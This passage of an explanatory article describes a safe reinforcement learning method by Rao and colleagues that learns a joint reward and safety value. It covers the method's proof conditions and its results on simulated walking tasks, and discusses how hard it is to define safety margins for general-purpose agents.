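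The choice of K matters a lot. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has three options. It can work beside a hot stove, where its safety margin stays at 0.5, or across the room, where the margin stays at 2. It can also reach over the stove and get burnt, which has a safety value of −0.2 even though the margin starts at 0.5.

| Option | Reward per step | Q if K = 10 | Q if K = 50 | Q if K = 132 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
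| Beside the stove | 6 | 5 | 23.1 | 60 |
| Across the room | 2 | 18.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Over the stove | 10 | at most −1.3 | at most −8 | at most −22.8 |

The robot never reaches over the stove. But when K is 10, it works across the room for a third of the reward it could earn by working beside the stove, which is also safe. It switches to the job beside the stove when K passes about 43. When K reaches 132, the cap on that job disappears, and the job scores its full discounted total of 60.

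Rao and colleagues show that the cap never affects safe behaviour if K is at least

( R + R/(1 − γ) ) / δ

where R is the largest possible reward and δ is the lowest safety value that any of the safe policies reaches. Here that is (10 + 100)/0.5 = 220. With γ at 0.99 it would be 2,020, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a much larger K.

### An inspector who can stop the count

Rao and colleagues also derive the joint value from the theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to end a process whose future is uncertain. We can imagine a robot that collects discounted rewards during the day until an inspector stops the count. The robot then gets roughly K times its safety value in place of the rest of the day's rewards. The inspector stops at whichever moment makes the robot's expected score lowest, and the robot chooses its policy knowing this.

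If the robot is safe and K is large, stopping would raise its score, so the inspector never stops and the robot gets its ordinary total. If the robot is going to fail, its safety value should already be negative at the start of the day. The inspector can then stop before the robot has earned anything, so the method can use a sum without letting good work in the morning make up for an accident in the afternoon.

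### What the proof requires

The safety value describes the current policy, which depends on the joint value, which depends on the safety value. Each value's update is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but the two updates together may not be, because a tiny change in Q can make a different action look best, and that action may have a very different safety value. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly, so that the safety value can catch up with each change of policy.

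They prove that this procedure converges to the highest reward any safe policy can earn, for problems small enough to store in a table. The proof has several conditions:

- The samples must give unbiased estimates of both updates, and the learned values must stay bounded.
- Both learning rates must shrink over time, and the joint value's rate must become negligible compared with the safety value's.
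- Every action that leaves the safe set must have a clearly negative safety value under at least one disturbance.
- Learning must end up near values that already make the agent choose only safe actions.
- K must be large enough, and δ must be above 0.

The proof assumes unbiased estimates, which is a problem when outcomes are random. The safety update takes the minimum of the present margin and an average over next states, but an agent usually sees only one next state at a time. In the earlier example of a 1 followed by a 4 or a 0, taking the minimum separately for each sample gives 0.5 on average, when the correct value is 1. This error makes the agent too cautious, which is safer than making it too bold, but the proof doesn't cover it.

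The condition on actions that leave the safe set can fail because discounting, as before, can make an unsafe path look safe. If leaving the safe set gives margins of 4, then 8, then −1 forever, the discounted safety value is −0.86 with γ at 0.99 but about 0.31 with γ at 0.9. Multiplying by K makes this wrongly positive value larger. Rao and colleagues assume that such errors don't occur, and explain why they can't derive this from the rest of their argument.

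Because of the requirement about where learning ends up, the proof shows only that once the learned values are close to safe ones, they stay close and then improve. It doesn't show that an agent will become safe from an arbitrary starting point. The guarantee also covers only the finished policy, not the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, δ is 0 and no finite K satisfies the formula. Rao and colleagues prove that the lost reward still shrinks to zero as K grows, if keeping a very small distance from the boundary gives up very little reward.

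### How often the trained agents broke the limit

Rao and colleagues first solved a small problem exactly. An object moves along a line and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 1.2 units out. They compared several methods with the best safe policy. One method, a *mask*, picks the safe action with the highest ordinary value.

| Method | Average reward lost | Largest loss |
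| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Safety filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

No method broke the limit. The joint value did best when K was 20,000, but when K was 10,000 it did worse than the much simpler mask. When a designer can compute exactly which actions are safe, learning the two values together gains little.

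The method looks more useful when neural networks have to estimate everything. Rao and colleagues trained agents on 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks. In three of them, safety meant staying upright. The other eight also had a speed limit, although the reward rose with speed. An opponent pushed on the agent's body throughout. The researchers tested five training runs per task, with 300 attempts per run. The table shows average reward for four of the tasks, with the average number of unsafe steps in brackets. The last two methods adjust how heavily they penalise unsafe steps, as in a CMDP.

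| Task | Joint value | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) | 462 (0.76) |

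The joint method's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 tasks and rounded to 0 in seven. The safety filter's cost also rounded to 0 in seven tasks, but its reward was lower than the joint method's in ten of the 11, so the joint method's clearest advantage over the filter is higher reward. The CMDP methods sometimes earned more reward than the joint method, but with a higher average cost in every case but one. In that case, a balancing task, SAC-Lagrangian also had a cost of 0 and earned less than one point more.

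Some training runs went much worse than these averages. The 0.03 for the hopper has a standard deviation of 0.08 across five runs, which is possible only if nearly all the failures came from one run. That agent must have fallen in about one attempt in six. One run also accounts for almost all of PPO-Lagrangian's 152.87. Anyone who wants to use such an agent would need to test the particular one they trained.

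The experiment compares training methods more than objectives, so its results also don't show that limits on average cost caused the CMDP agents' failures. Rao and colleagues gave those agents a budget of 0, which in theory forbids any breach. The agents broke the limit because they hadn't learned to meet it.

Some settings favoured a good result. The researchers tuned K for each task and chose the highest value that caused no breaches or instability. They also used pushes that were challenging but not so strong that every method failed often. When they varied K from 200 to 2,000 on four tasks, larger values generally raised the reward and changed the cost little, but the walker's training became unstable at high values. The networks' joint value learned at half the rate of the safety value, but the proof requires that ratio to shrink towards 0.

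### Who writes the limit for a general-purpose agent?

All these experiments use a safety margin defined in advance. For a walking machine, the margin can be based on the body's height and angle, or on the gap between its speed and the speed limit. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-defined, continuous margin and an agent that can observe the full state. They add that people often can't specify such margins perfectly in unstructured surroundings.

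It is hard to say what the margin would measure for a general-purpose agent. The household robot's distance from the stove is a number that changes smoothly as the robot moves. An assistant that handles its owner's email would need a number for how close a message is to revealing a secret or ruining a friendship. One added word could make a safe message disastrous, and the number may depend on what the recipient already knows, which the agent can't observe.

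The owner, the developer and the people the agent deals with may also disagree about where the limit belongs. With a sum, a designer can trade their interests against each other, but with a strict limit, the designer must decide whose objections can stop the work. If any one of them can stop it, the safe set may be empty.

The method of Rao and colleagues learns which actions will lead to a low margin, given the correct margin in every state the agent visits. A designer might instead try to learn the margin itself from people's judgments. If the learned margin for a harmful state were 0.1 instead of −0.1, the agent would treat the state as safe and could stay there to collect the reward. With K at 220, that small error would change the cap on the agent's value from −22 to 22. Tests on walking machines can't show how common such errors would be, because the simulator supplies the exact margin.

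The simulated agents also learned over about five million steps, and could fall as often as necessary. An agent that handles real email or real money can't learn where the limit is by crossing it thousands of times. Its designers would need either a realistic simulation, which for open-ended work has to include other people, or a cautious starting policy and a safe way to explore from there. Rao and colleagues say safety during training would require both of these last two, and their method assumes neither.
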